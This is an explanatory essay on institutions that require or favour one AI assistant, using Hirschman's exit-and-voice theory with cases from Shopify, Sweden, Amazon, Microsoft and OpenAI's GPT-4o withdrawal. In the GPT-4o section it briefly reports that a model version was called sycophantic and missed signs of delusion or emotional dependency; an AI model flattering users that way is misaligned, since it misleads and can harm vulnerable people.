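# Institutional mandates to use a single AI system and their effect on user voice

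## What it means to require one AI assistant

An institutional AI mandate is a rule that makes one named AI assistant compulsory, or the only one permitted, for the people who work or study at an institution. AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Microsoft Copilot answer typed requests using a large language model, a system trained on huge quantities of text to generate text. When a school, company or ministry acquires an assistant for its members, it separates two roles that a private subscriber combines. The *buyer* is the institution that signs and pays for the contract, and the *user* is the employee, student or official who works with the assistant. The *supplier* is the company that sells it.

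A private subscriber who dislikes an assistant can respond in two ways, which the economist Albert Hirschman called *exit* and *voice*. Exit means leaving. The subscriber cancels and takes the monthly fee to a competitor, without needing anyone's agreement or giving a reason. Voice means complaining or pressing for change from within, which takes effort and achieves nothing unless somebody with the power to change the product pays attention.

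Under a mandate, users mostly cannot stop using the AI system, though the institution that buys it still can, at least in principle. Journalists and managers use the word "mandate" for rules that differ widely in how much choice they leave users.

### Four arrangements

The rules differ in whether users can refuse to use AI at all and whether they can do the same work with a different AI.

| What the institution does | Can the user refuse AI? | Can the user choose another AI? |
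|---|---|---|
| Requires AI use, leaves the choice of tool open | No | Yes |
| Supplies one assistant, allows others (default provision) | Yes | Yes |
| Approves one assistant, blocks others | Yes | No |
| Requires one named assistant and counts its use | No | No |

Only the last two rows are mandates in the sense defined above.

The best-known example of required AI with an open choice of tool is a memo that Tobi Lütke, chief executive of the e-commerce company Shopify, sent to staff in March 2025 and then posted publicly because it was leaking. Lütke called effective use of AI "a fundamental expectation of everyone at Shopify", including executives, and told staff they were welcome to try opting out but that it would not work. Nolan (2025) reported in *Shopify CEO tells employees to prove AI can’t do jobs* that before hiring, teams had to show why AI could not do the work, and that the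 company would add questions about AI use to performance reviews. SHRM, the American association of human-resources managers, listed the memo among the clearest corporate mandates so far. The memo did not make any particular product compulsory. Staff had an internal chat site, and developers also had the coding assistants Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code ready to run, so a developer who found one of them poor could switch to another the same day.

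Canada's federal government allows departments to provide Microsoft Copilot as a default assistant but does not require them to. In 2025 the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, which sets administrative policy for federal departments, issued the *Microsoft Copilot for Work (Web Browser Chat Based Application) Policy Implementation Notice*. The notice is addressed to the people who manage office computers and applies only "if their government institution chooses to make the application available". Before making Copilot available, those administrators must activate a data-protection setting, enable the tool in the sidebar of Microsoft's browser and restrict logins to government accounts. Employees may enter only unclassified information. Institutions should also announce when the tool is available and provide support, and the Secretariat may audit which of them have enabled it. The notice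 does not require employees to use Copilot or forbid them from using another assistant, and it refers them to a separate guide for their use of "any generative AI".

Sweden's government went further on October 26, 2026, by blocking ChatGPT and Claude on the computers of the prime minister's staff and the ministries. According to Il Post's *Il governo svedese ha bloccato l'accesso ad alcuni servizi di intelligenza artificiale* (2026), anyone who tries to open them is redirected to Copilot. Officials can still draft a briefing without AI, but they have lost the option of drafting it with a competitor's product, though the block is incomplete. Euronews' *Swedish government blocks ChatGPT and Claude* (2026) described a ban on the browser versions, and InternetUA's *Уряд Швеції заблокував ChatGPT і Claude на службових комп’ютерах* (2026), relying on Swedish public broadcasters, added that some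 staff can still use both assistants through an internal platform called Intric.

*When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes the strictest arrangement, at a Chinese medical-device company. The company opened its own assistant to staff on March 1, 2025, but only 14.8% of them tried it in the first month. On March 31 the chief executive's office ordered all non-production employees, about 5,000 people, to submit at least 200 queries a month. Employees who missed the target received a formal warning the first time and a fine of 200 yuan, about 2% of average monthly pay, for repeated failures. In July headquarters lowered the target to 100 after branches reported that employees found 200 too time-consuming, but 15 branches kept enforcing the old target until the end of the year. Even if employees could use other chatbots, queries there would not have counted toward the quota,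 so another assistant could supplement the company's tool but not replace it. Slashdot's *Is Mandating AI Use in the Workplace Backfiring?* (2026) quoted a Washington Post report that some other employers now require a set number of tokens (the word fragments in which suppliers meter use) or a set amount of time on AI platforms.

Many institutions fit more than one row of the table. The education department of New South Wales, in Australia, runs an assistant called NSWEduChat for its staff and for public school students from Year 5 to Year 12. According to the department's *NSWEduChat* page, teachers can still reach most free AI tools, although the department does not endorse them, while students on department networks can reach only tools that have passed the department's assessment. NSWEduChat is therefore default provision for teachers and close to a mandate for students while they are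 on those networks. The US Senate has a closed list that allows some choice. It has approved Gemini, ChatGPT and Copilot, and FedScoop reported that each employee can have one free license, for either Gemini or ChatGPT.

An arrangement can also change within months, so a description of one needs a date. In a November 2025 memo, Amazon told its engineers that it recommended its own coding tool, Kiro. It would keep supporting existing tools but planned to support no additional ones from outside the company. According to Reuters' *Amazon pushes in-house AI coding tool Kiro over competitors', memo shows* (2025), this seemed to rule out popular rivals such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Engineers objected, and about 1,500 of them backed a call to adopt Claude Code, according to TechRepublic's *Amazon Engineers Revolt Over AI Tool Restrictions*, which cites Business Insider for the figure.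 Tangermann's *Amazon Pushed Its Employees to Use Its In-House AI Coding Tool* reports that Amazon opened both rivals to staff half a year after the memo.

### Who decides how the assistant behaves

A user who wants an assistant to behave differently has to reckon with three parties, each of which controls a different layer of it.

The company that trained the model, its developer, controls the deepest layer. After the model has learned from general text, the developer puts it through *post-training*. People write or rate sample answers, and the developer adjusts the model to produce more answers that the raters prefer and that fit the developer's written guidelines. Much of what users notice as the model's character comes from post-training, including how readily it refuses, how much it flatters, and how it handles a question it cannot answer. Every customer of that model gets the results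 at once.

On top of this, the buyer adds the *institution's settings*, which are the instructions, filters and feature switches that its administrators control. These can change how the AI responds. In NSWEduChat, students can use only a "student mode" that withholds direct answers and replies with guidance and open-ended questions. The department chose this behavior, though a thirteen-year-old who asks for the solution to an equation and gets a question back may think the AI is being difficult. Teachers can switch the mode off for their own sessions, but students cannot.

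Some buyers change the model itself as well as its settings. The medical-device company that Gong and colleagues studied took models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek and trained them further on its own technical documents, customer records and regulatory files. A buyer that runs its own chatbot can also replace the model inside it. When President Donald Trump ordered the US government to stop using Anthropic's models, the State Department kept its internal chatbot but switched the model from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to OpenAI's GPT-4.1, with some early problems, according to TechRadar.

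The user controls the third layer, the prompt, which includes the wording of the request, any attached documents, and follow-up corrections. A good prompt can change an answer a great deal, but only within what the other two layers permit. Unless the user can save instructions, they have to repeat them in every new conversation.

Users can't always tell who built the model they are using, because the supplier may not have built it. Amazon's Kiro relies in large part on Anthropic's technology, so an engineer's complaint about its code might concern either company's work. Everingham notes in *NSW rolls out EduChat AI tool to all public school students* that NSWEduChat runs on several language models. Complaints about a filter belong with the buyer's administrators, who can change it in an afternoon, but complaints about flattery or a bad refusal may need to go to the developer, with whom the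 user has no contract and often no communication.

### Why institutions settle on one assistant

The reasons for standardizing are mostly good ones, though they do not all lead to the same rule.

Officials most often cite data protection. People paste contracts, medical notes and draft policy into chatbots, and what happens to that text depends on the supplier's terms, which individual users are badly placed to read, let alone negotiate. The Swedish government objected that staff were using services whose operators had signed no agreement with it on the security of shared information. It authorized Copilot after a risk assessment and added safeguards. Technology companies reason the same way. Okemwa (2026) reports in *Microsoft blocks Claude Fable 5 for employees* that Microsoft temporarily barred its employees from using the model in June 2026 because of Anthropic's new data-retention policy.

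Price is another reason to require a single assistant. The Canadian government's version of Copilot comes with a Microsoft license that its shared IT agency had already bought. Creative HQ, a New Zealand consultancy, said that staff in much of that country's public sector get Copilot because it is part of the existing office license, and that IT departments block everything else. Using an existing license spares the institution a new contract, but it also means the choice may have had little to do with how well the assistant answers.

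Equal access matters most in schools. If each family finds its own AI, some children will have a paid subscription and others a free version or nothing. When New South Wales extended NSWEduChat to all its public school students from Year 5 in late 2025, the government argued that a free tool for everyone would help close the digital divide, according to Moree Online News' *Term 4 roll-out of purpose-built AI education tool to NSW public schools* (2025). That is a strong argument for giving every student an assistant, but it is no reason to stop a student from using a second one.

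Training and support are cheaper when everyone uses the same assistant. One New South Wales teacher described asking colleagues what a good prompt would be, and the department has adapted its tool to the local curriculum, so it recognizes the state's names for stages of schooling. Shopify's staff also shared prompts on internal channels while using several tools, so a single assistant helps with this but isn't necessary.

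Accountability is another reason to require one assistant. If an official relies on an AI summary that turns out to be wrong, the institution may need to check what the official asked and what the AI answered, which it can't do if the official used a private account. Work versions keep records. *Your Work AI Tool Is a Witness* (Illingworth, 2026) explains that Microsoft's compliance software audits every Copilot interaction and copies prompts and answers into a hidden folder in the user's mailbox, where compliance staff can search them. Illingworth never types anything personal into the university's Copilot, despite knowing of no case in which an employer had disciplined someone for the contents of such a log. The records that make officials accountable also give users a reason to withhold things, perhaps including complaints about the tool.

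These reasons make a convincing case for an institution to buy an assistant and vet its terms, but a weaker case for permitting only one. The Swedish objection was to missing agreements, and a government can sign agreements with more than one company. Some Swedish staff already have approved access to the blocked assistants through Intric. Price and ease of support favor a single product, and for a small school with one IT technician, they may well be reason enough to permit only one.

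### Mandates and default provision

Many deals that the press reports as mandates only make an assistant available by default. Even when a government or university announces that it is giving an assistant to hundreds of thousands of people, often nobody has to use it. *CSU went all-in on AI* (Farzan, 2026) contrasts California State University with the University of California, which has no single systemwide product, but a systemwide purchase does not show that any student must use the product. Evidence of a requirement would be a rule that people must use the assistant, or a block on the alternatives. For example, the NSW Department of Education's *Student use of NSWEduChat* page only recommends the tool to students, and the restriction is in the network rules.

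People can also face more pressure to use the assistant than the formal rules suggest. A lecturer who sets an exercise in the supplied assistant makes it compulsory for that exercise, whatever the university's policy, and a manager who asks about AI use at every review can create similar pressure.

The distinction affects how to interpret almost any evidence about these systems. Under default provision, a user who finds the assistant poor can stop using it or switch to another, perhaps at their own expense, and the buyer will see usage fall. Where the institution blocks the alternatives, the same user must give up AI for that task or turn to *unapproved use*, the use of an assistant the institution has not authorized. Where the institution counts queries, a disliked assistant can have the same monthly total as a popular one. High usage is therefore some evidence of satisfaction under default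 provision, but almost none where queries are counted. Even under default provision, a user who leaves puts less pressure on the supplier than a private subscriber who cancels, because where the buyer pays a fixed fee for each person covered, the supplier loses no money when one of them stops using the assistant, at least until the contract comes up for renewal.

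## What a supplier learns when users can leave

When private subscribers cancel, the supplier loses money, and a rise in cancellations is often its first evidence that the product has got worse. Hirschman built a theory on this in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), a book on how companies, public services and political parties decline and recover. He assumed that every organization sometimes performs badly, through carelessness or bad luck, and asked what would alert its managers while they could still fix the problem.

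Exit alerts a supplier to falling quality through lost revenue, which prompts managers to look for the cause. But if very few customers leave, managers may not notice, and if nearly everyone leaves at once, the company may fail before it can repair the product. Hirschman therefore thought a company needed a mixture of alert customers, who leave quickly, and inert ones, whose payments give it time to recover. Competition can also hide a decline when several companies' products get worse together. Each company loses its own dissatisfied customers but picks up its rivals', so none sees its income fall.

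Lost revenue is also a poor guide to what went wrong. *Models of Man and Models of Policy*, an essay on Hirschman's ideas in a health-policy journal, points out that exit may leave a company unsure what its customers disliked, whereas voice is "rich in information". Hirschman (2008) notes in *Exit and voice* that the two are not mutually exclusive. A subscriber, for example, may complain for a month before canceling.

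### Why the most demanding customers leave first

Hirschman noticed that a fall in quality can drive away the customers who valued the product most, whereas a price rise usually drives away those who valued it least.

Suppose an assistant costs $20 a month. A casual user thinks it is worth $22, and a lawyer who checks contracts with it all day thinks it is worth $60. If the price rises to $25, the casual user cancels and the lawyer stays. If instead the price stays the same but the assistant starts to misread long documents, the casual user, who rarely gives it any, may value it at $21 and stay. The lawyer may value it at $15 and cancel, and the supplier then loses the user who could have described the fault most precisely.

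Which users leave first depends on the available alternatives. Those who care a great deal about quality leave early if they can get something better, even at a higher price. If the only alternatives are worse, they may be the last to leave, and they have a strong reason to complain while they stay.

Hirschman's main example was the Nigerian railway in the 1960s. It did badly even at carrying peanuts some 800 miles from the north of the country to the ports, a distance at which trains should have had a clear advantage over trucks. Hirschman argued that competition from trucks failed to make the railway improve partly because it could draw on public money, so its managers did not much fear losing freight income. The shippers who minded bad service most had also already switched to trucks, which left few people to complain. He thought the railway might have done better if the trucks had not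 existed. He worried about American public schools for the same reason, since the parents most willing to fight for better teaching could move their children to private schools.

An assistant that an institution supplies by default, without blocking others, is much like that railway. The members who care most about good answers can buy a better one themselves. Under a fixed fee, the supplier is still paid for them and may save the cost of computing their answers, but it stops hearing from them.

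### When blocking exit strengthens voice

Hirschman thought that keeping everyone in was better than letting some people leave only if departures drained away the most alert customers without pushing managers to improve, and if voice would be effective once those customers had to stay. The railway example therefore seems to favor mandates only where both conditions hold. In that case, demanding users who have to stay might fight for a better assistant, and everyone else would benefit.

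The first condition often holds for an assistant sold for a fixed fee. The second is much harder to meet because it requires users who care enough to complain, a channel that reaches someone able to change the assistant, and a supplier or buyer with a reason to respond.

Many users do care, particularly those who spend hours a day with the assistant. But complaining takes time, and any improvement also benefits those who kept quiet, so each person has some reason to leave it to a colleague. Some of the most demanding users will give up on AI for the task or secretly use another tool. A user who has never tried a competitor may not know that the answers could be better. Amazon's engineers asked for Claude Code by name when the company steered them toward Kiro, but a new official whose office has only ever permitted one assistant could not make such a specific request.

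Users more often have a channel for complaints about the institution's own rules than for complaints about the model. The Chinese medical-device company could halve its query quota after branches objected, because its headquarters had set it. A complaint about the model may have to pass through the buyer and the supplier to reach the developer.

Managers listen to complaints partly because the people complaining might leave. Blocking exit may therefore produce more complaints while giving managers less reason to act on them, a tension Hirschman recognized in his own argument. Under a mandate, the choice to leave passes from users to the buyer, who may not be able to leave either. A supplier could still respond out of professional pride or fear of bad publicity, and a school or ministry may answer to voters, but these pressures are less regular than a monthly loss of income.

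Feedback from people who cannot leave may also be hard to use. Asparouhova argued in *No exit* that much of the outrage on social networks is dissent from people with nowhere else to go, and worried that demanding a say in a platform's governance strengthens users' ties to it when they could be looking for alternatives. People stay on social networks because their friends and audiences are there. Private subscribers to an AI assistant have much less of this kind of reason to stay, but an employer's rule can similarly keep employees from leaving. Employees will probably express their anger more quietly, though, since the manager who imposed the tool may also write their performance review.

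Hirschman's claim is plausible but needs more testing. Researchers have studied his general model in many settings, but relatively little of the work on public services examines how the option of leaving affects people's willingness to complain.

### The same decline under two contracts

An example shows how much a contract can change what the supplier learns. Suppose 10,000 people each pay $20 a month for an assistant, the price VentureBeat gave for ChatGPT Plus in August 2025. The supplier receives $200,000 a month. If quality falls and 8% of the subscribers cancel, the supplier loses 800 × $20 = $16,000 in the first month, and the same amount every month that those 800 people stay away.

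Now suppose a university has bought the 10,000 seats at the same price under a 36-month contract, worth $7.2 million in total. Quality falls by the same amount at the end of month six, and the same 800 people would cancel if the subscriptions were their own. The supplier still receives the full $200,000 a month for the remaining 30 months, after which the university decides whether to renew. Losing 800 private subscribers would have cost the supplier $480,000 over those 30 months.

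| | 10,000 private subscribers | One contract for 10,000 seats |
|---|---|---|
| Income lost in the first month | $16,000 | $0 |
| Wait before any income is lost | Up to a month | 30 months |
| Number of separate decisions | 10,000 | 1 |
| Monthly income lost if the customers in question leave | $16,000 | $200,000 |
| Who can give a reason | Each person who cancels | The university's negotiators |

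Financially, the university's decision matters more, because it puts 12.5 times as much monthly income at risk as the 800 cancellations do. But if the fall in quality makes the university eight percentage points more likely to leave, the expected loss is 8% of $200,000, or $16,000 a month, the same as from the cancellations, although it starts two and a half years later.

The supplier can infer far more from 10,000 decisions than from one. If each subscriber independently has an 8% chance of canceling, the standard deviation of the number who cancel is √(10,000 × 0.08 × 0.92), or about 27 people, so the total will fall between roughly 750 and 850 about 95% of the time. A supplier that normally loses 4% of its subscribers in a month, or about 400, would be almost certain that something had changed. A single renewal decision can't reveal a change of that size. If the university's chance of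 leaving rose from 10% to 18%, it would still renew 82% of the time, and the supplier couldn't tell from the renewal that anything had gone wrong.

Real subscribers do not decide independently, because they read the same news and talk to each other. A supplier with hundreds of institutional customers can also look for a pattern across their renewals to better estimate how many are dissatisfied, but each institution would still decide long after its users had noticed the problem.

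A university may give a supplier more detailed feedback than individual subscribers do. Somebody who cancels a subscription need not give a reason, while a university's negotiators can tell the supplier what they want changed. But they can only raise the problems they have heard about. They are likely to know a lot about price, security and administration, and much less about whether the assistant explains chemistry well to a second-year student.

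The supplier can see from its own records within days that people are using the assistant less, without waiting for the contract renewal. If the contract charges by use, the supplier also loses revenue immediately, which puts some of the same pressure on it as cancellations by individual customers would. Under a fixed fee, it can ignore the decline without immediately losing revenue. If users are required to make a minimum number of queries, usage may not fall at all.

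### The return of GPT-4o

Private subscribers forced OpenAI into an unusually fast reversal in August 2025. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on August 7, it removed GPT-4o and several other older models from the consumer version of ChatGPT with no transition period. Old conversations reopened in the nearest GPT-5 equivalent. Willison (2025), in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, followed the reaction on Reddit, where users flooded a question-and-answer session with OpenAI's team with objections. One said they relied on the older model for creative collaboration, role-play and "emotional nuance", and that GPT-5 felt different enough to disrupt their work. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quoted a post with 10,000 upvotes whose writer credited GPT-4o with helping them through depression and was now "done" with OpenAI.

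By noon in California on August 8, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had replied that GPT-4o would return for Plus subscribers and that the company would "watch usage to determine how long to support it". By August 12 the model was available by default to all paying users, and Altman promised plenty of notice before any future removal.

*OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* (Ticong, 2025) reported that users were leaving as well as complaining. A single day is very little time for cancellations to affect monthly revenue, so the complaints and the prospect of further cancellations probably influenced the decision to reinstate GPT-4o more than income already lost. The complaints also showed OpenAI what users wanted back. A fall in subscriptions after the launch of GPT-5 could have meant that people disliked its price, speed or mistakes, and OpenAI could not have worked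 out from the numbers alone that many of them missed the older model's warmth.

The protest had some influence on later models. When OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o after all, it wrote that users' feedback had "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which gave users more control over warmth and enthusiasm and a choice of base styles, such as Friendly. Some users protested again, but Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Fortune* that this time the company was determined to go ahead, and OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT on February 13.

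OpenAI justified the decision by saying that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. This shows how much weight usage carried, but the figure is a weaker measure of demand than it looks, because GPT-4o had come back only for paying customers. If the 0.1% is a share of all ChatGPT users, most of them could not have selected the model.

A model isn't better because users fight for it. Subscribers who threaten to leave tell a supplier what they like, and some may like being flattered. Critics had called a version of GPT-4o sycophantic, meaning it flattered and agreed with people too readily, and OpenAI had acknowledged cases in which the model failed to recognize signs of delusion or emotional dependency.

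People who could not cancel also benefited from the protest. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for its Enterprise and Edu customers as well as private subscribers. This qualifies the worked example in an important way, because an employee under a mandate gets some protection from the public's freedom to leave as long as institutions and the public use the same models. That protection doesn't cover features that only institutions have, such as a school's student mode or a ministry's filters. Institutions may also control access to the older models. OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* describes a setting that lets a workspace keep selected older models for a limited transition period, so an employee can use one only if the institution has turned the setting on.

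### The campaign to quit ChatGPT

Six months later, people left ChatGPT over OpenAI's work with the US military rather than over the chatbot's answers. At the end of February 2026, Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government ended its contract with the company. OpenAI quickly agreed to supply its models to classified military networks, and a campaign called QuitGPT urged people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions.

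The size of the ChatGPT boycott is uncertain, partly because news outlets described the same sort of count in different ways. Farrant (2026), in *'Cancel ChatGPT'*, reported on March 2 that the campaign claimed more than 1.5 million people had taken action. IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Users Revolt* (2026) described 1.5 million people who had signed a pledge to delete the app. Neowin's *Anthropic is now officially labelled a "supply chain risk" in the US* (2026) stated that well over 2.5 million had already stopped using ChatGPT. But according to The Business Standard's *Over 2.5m users boycott ChatGPT after OpenAI-Pentagon deal*, the 2.5 million figure was based on website pledges, social media shares and app data. The campaign's website let visitors tick several kinds of action, only one of which was canceling a subscription, and its total appears to have included people who ticked any of them.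 The number of paying customers who left could therefore be far below either figure. Even 2.5 million would be less than 0.3% of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users.

App data gives firmer evidence that some people left. Tech Newsday's *QuitGPT* (2026), citing the analytics company Sensor Tower, reported that US uninstalls of ChatGPT rose 295% on Saturday, February 28, from the day before. ChatGPT's US downloads fell 13% that day and another 5% on Sunday. Claude's US downloads rose 37% on February 27 and 51% the next day. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* that Claude passed ChatGPT in Apple's rankings.

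These figures show a sudden movement toward a competitor, but not how much money OpenAI lost. A percentage rise in uninstalls does not show how many people deleted the app. Many of them may have been using the free version, and deleting an app from a phone does not by itself cancel a subscription. IBTimes UK called the financial implications unclear. The campaign did make the reasons for leaving much clearer than usual, because it announced them as people left.

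Someone whose university supplied ChatGPT could have signed the pledge and deleted the app, but the university's payments would have continued.

The dispute that started the campaign also shows how a large buyer's exit works. According to Neowin, Anthropic's contract had a ceiling of $200 million over two years. To match that, about 417,000 private subscribers would each have to withhold $20 a month for two years. The government also gave an explicit reason, but it concerned what the military wanted to do with Claude. Because of this dispute, the State Department switched its employees' internal chatbot from Claude to an OpenAI model, although the dispute was unrelated to how well Claude had answered them.

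### Microsoft and Claude Code

Within a few months, Microsoft moved from offering a choice of AI coding tools to something close to a mandate. It owns GitHub, which makes Copilot CLI, and in late 2025 it also began giving some of its engineers Anthropic's competing Claude Code. With both tools, a developer types an instruction and the AI edits files and runs programs to carry it out. At first, Microsoft expected these engineers to use both products and send feedback on how they compared, according to Windows Report's *Microsoft Quietly Adopts Claude Code While Marketing GitHub Copilot*, which drew on reporting by The Verge.

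Shortly after April 29, 2026, Microsoft announced internally that it would end most engineers' Claude Code licenses in about a month and directed them to Copilot CLI. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, by Microsoft researchers Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), confirms the decision. The Verge reported the cancellations in May, and Angelo (2026), in *Microsoft reports are exposing AI's real cost problem*, took them as a sign that AI can cost more than the employees who use it. Cost is a plausible motive, since a large organization can spend millions of dollars a year on tokens. But Copilot CLI uses tokens too, so cost alone would explain the choice between the tools only if Microsoft pays less for its own.

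Microsoft has long had another argument for making employees use its products, a practice its staff have called "dogfooding" since the 1980s. Microsoft (2023) explained that the company learns from internal use and improves the product accordingly. This is Hirschman's point about the railway, applied to coding tools. If Copilot CLI failed, engineers who could switch to Claude Code might do so quietly, while those who couldn't would have to report the failure. Microsoft's engineers are also unusually well placed to use voice, because they can describe a software fault precisely and work for the company that can fix it.

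Some of Murphy-Hill and colleagues' results fit this argument. They compared the number of pull requests (proposed code changes) that each engineer merged in weeks using Copilot CLI or Claude Code with the number in weeks using neither. Engineers who used only Copilot CLI merged 24.9% more in the weeks they used it, and those who used only Claude Code merged 11.4% more. The difference surprised the researchers because public comparisons in early 2026 generally favored Claude Code. One of their two explanations is that Microsoft, as GitHub's owner, had helped fit Copilot CLI to the way its own engineers work. The other is that engineers used the tools for different kinds of task.

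The figures don't show which of these explanations is right, or that Copilot CLI is the better tool. The comparison leaves out everyone who used both tools, the people best able to judge them. Counting merged pull requests also favors small, frequent changes and reveals little about the quality of the code. The researchers acknowledge that they work for a company that sells one of the products. All of the data comes from before the withdrawal, so Copilot CLI gained any advantage it had while some engineers still had an alternative.

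The study also shows what Microsoft could learn from engineers who were free to stop using a tool. The researchers counted an engineer as retained if they used Copilot CLI on at least five of the first 14 days. Engineers who had used the older Copilot inside their code editors were more likely to try the new tool than those who had not, but their odds of staying with it were 12% to 15% lower. Murphy-Hill and colleagues suggest this was because they had a familiar tool to go back to. A product team could investigate what the older tool still did better for these engineers. If Microsoft had removed the older tool, many of them would presumably have stayed with the new one, and the team would have had no reason to investigate what it lacked.

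Voluntary use is also an imperfect measure of preference. Engineers whose direct manager used Copilot CLI had 82% higher odds of trying it, but only 22% higher odds of continuing to use it. The researchers acknowledge that some engineers may have taken their manager's use as an instruction.

The researchers were stricter about open compulsion, ending their data on April 29, before the forced move, because engineers whom Microsoft had taken off Claude Code would otherwise appear to have chosen Copilot CLI. Microsoft can still ask those engineers what is wrong with Copilot CLI, and it may get more bug reports than before. But it will find it harder to learn whether they would prefer another tool, and their memory of Claude Code will become less useful as both products change.

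Most institutions with a mandate don't own the company that makes their assistant, so unlike Microsoft, they can't order its developers to fix a fault. But they could do what Microsoft did in January and give a group of users two assistants and ask how they compare.

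## Unapproved tools, minimal use and misleading usage figures

Users who cannot openly switch assistants, and who doubt that complaining would change anything, still have some control over how they work. Some privately use another assistant. Others use the required one as little as they can, or send it requests only because someone is tracking their usage. The buyer and the supplier can easily misread the resulting usage data.

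| What the user does | What the buyer sees | What the supplier sees | What they may wrongly conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses another assistant privately | Low use of the approved one, perhaps a security alert | Fewer requests from the same number of paid seats | Staff don't need AI, or need training |
| Uses the required one as little as possible | A few queries from nearly everyone | A high share of active users | Nearly everyone has adopted it |
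| Uses it only to be counted | Targets met and totals rising | Growing demand, and more income if it charges by use | Staff find it valuable |

The same person may use an unapproved tool and make minimal use of the approved one in a single week. For example, an analyst might draft a report in a private ChatGPT account, then ask the company's assistant a few questions to which they already know the answers. The company counts the analyst as a regular user of its assistant. OpenAI also gains a user, but it cannot tell that the analyst came because the company's assistant kept misreading spreadsheets.

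### How common unapproved use is

*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), published by the University of Melbourne and the accounting and consulting firm KPMG, is the largest of the recent academic surveys. Its results on work come from more than 32,000 workers in 47 countries, according to Melbourne Business School's *Media and Events* page. The researchers asked workers who used AI, "How do you access AI tools used for work?", and let them choose several answers. Of these workers, 70% used free public tools, 42% used tools from their employer and 18% used public tools they paid for themselves.

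Using a free public tool does not necessarily break a rule, because 41% of employees said their organization had no policy on generative AI. Asked separately how often they had used AI in ways that contravened policies or guidelines, 44% of AI users reported doing so, including 13% who answered "rarely". This is not the share who used an unapproved tool, because people can also contravene a policy with an approved assistant, for instance by giving it a confidential file. The figures are also from 2024, and workplace AI has changed a great deal since.

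A more recent survey of university staff by EDUCAUSE, an American association for technology in higher education, received 1,960 responses between late September and mid-October 2025, according to The EDU Ledger. For work-related tasks, 56% had used AI tools that their institution did not provide, though, as with the Melbourne figures, the institution may still have allowed them. Only 10% said their institution provided none of the tools they wanted, according to AIR (2026), an association of university data analysts that took part in the survey. Most of those who used outside tools therefore probably already had at least one tool they wanted from their institution. *The Impact of AI on Work in Higher Education* (EDUCAUSE, 2026) was sponsored by the video-call company Zoom and states that Zoom had no editorial influence.

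Other careful surveys do not ask whether employers permit the AI tools people use. The European Working Conditions Survey of 2024, an official EU survey, asked whether people use AI at work "that simplifies complex mental tasks or makes recommendations", naming ChatGPT among its examples. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026) notes that the yes-or-no answers do not show how often people use it. In July 2026 the research group Epoch AI questioned 1,103 employed Americans from a panel recruited by random sampling. It asked the 469 who had used AI for work that week whether they mostly used a free plan, a subscription from their employer, one they paid for themselves, or both kinds of subscription.

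None of these surveys compares mandates with default provision. The nearest comparison is in the Melbourne study, where misuse, such as uploading company information to public tools, was most common among AI users whose employers had banned generative AI (67%, against 33% where there was no policy). The University of Melbourne and KPMG suggest that bans may be ineffective, but the comparison leaves out people whom a ban had stopped from using AI. Some employers may also have banned AI after discovering misuse. Among employees who never used AI at work, 14% said one reason was that their employer did not approve or allow it, so bans do seem to deter some people.

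### A security breach and a source of information

Security staff have good reason to worry about unapproved use. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) recounts that Samsung banned generative AI tools in 2023 after finding that employees had uploaded sensitive source code to a public chatbot. The same paper cites a 2025 IBM study in which one organization in five had suffered a breach because of unapproved AI. Breaches cost organizations with heavy unapproved use $670,000 more on average. Some of that difference may reflect weak security in general, since an organization that doesn't notice private chatbots may miss other problems too. But unapproved use is risky whatever the exact cost. In the Melbourne survey, 48% of AI users had uploaded company information to a public tool. *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026) adds that personal accounts reduce what an organization can see and audit.

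Unapproved use can also reveal a need that approved tools do not meet. *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025), an interview study of blind and low-vision software professionals, found people secretly using AI at companies that had prohibited it. One participant described trying not to use it, but said that in a meeting they could not press a series of buttons to find a chat message while colleagues waited, so the ban removed a practical aid to doing their job. Another participant, who sometimes had colleagues reporting to them, had "turned a blind eye" to such use when the work seemed better for it. This participant had a little authority and knew that the tools helped, but had a reason not to tell anyone who could change the rule.

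*Shadow AI is actually the symptom* (Hale, 2026) blames unapproved use on failures in policies, tools and training. That is often plausible, but unapproved use alone does not show which of them failed. An employee may prefer an unapproved assistant's answers, or may have used it at home for two years. The institution's settings may block a feature they need, or they may not want their questions in a log that compliance staff can search. A better model would help in only some of these cases.

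To find out, the buyer has to ask, and employees have reason not to answer. In the Melbourne survey, 61% had avoided revealing their AI use. An employee who reports that ChatGPT handles contracts better than the approved assistant is also admitting to putting a contract into ChatGPT. If the institution punishes every admission, it will hear very few. It can still stop people from uploading client files while asking them anonymously which tasks they take elsewhere and why. The security problem is usually more urgent, but blocking the private tool without asking leaves the approved assistant's fault in place and removes one of the few signs of it.

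### People who barely use the assistant

Suppliers often report how many seats they have sold, which is a poor measure of use. According to Tom's Guide's *Microsoft reportedly 'struggling' to convince companies to buy Copilot*, the drug company Amgen bought Microsoft Copilot for 20,000 people, and more than a year later its employees were also using ChatGPT. A count of seats sold would still have included all 20,000.

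The market-research firm Recon Analytics surveyed more than 150,000 Americans between July 2025 and January 2026. According to *Platform vs. Point Solution* (Sneider, 2026), the survey found that 35.8% of employees with access to Copilot used it, compared with 83.1% for ChatGPT. Among people who had stopped using Copilot, 44.2% said their main reason was distrust of its answers.

The claim that 76% of employees who have both products choose ChatGPT comes from the same survey. Product Impact Pod's *Microsoft's Copilot Problem Isn't Adoption. It's Coerced Adoption* repeats it as evidence of what happens when employers push a tool on people who never asked for one. But the 150,000 respondents are the whole sample, and neither article gives the number who had both products or the wording of the question, so the claim deserves less confidence than the survey's size suggests.

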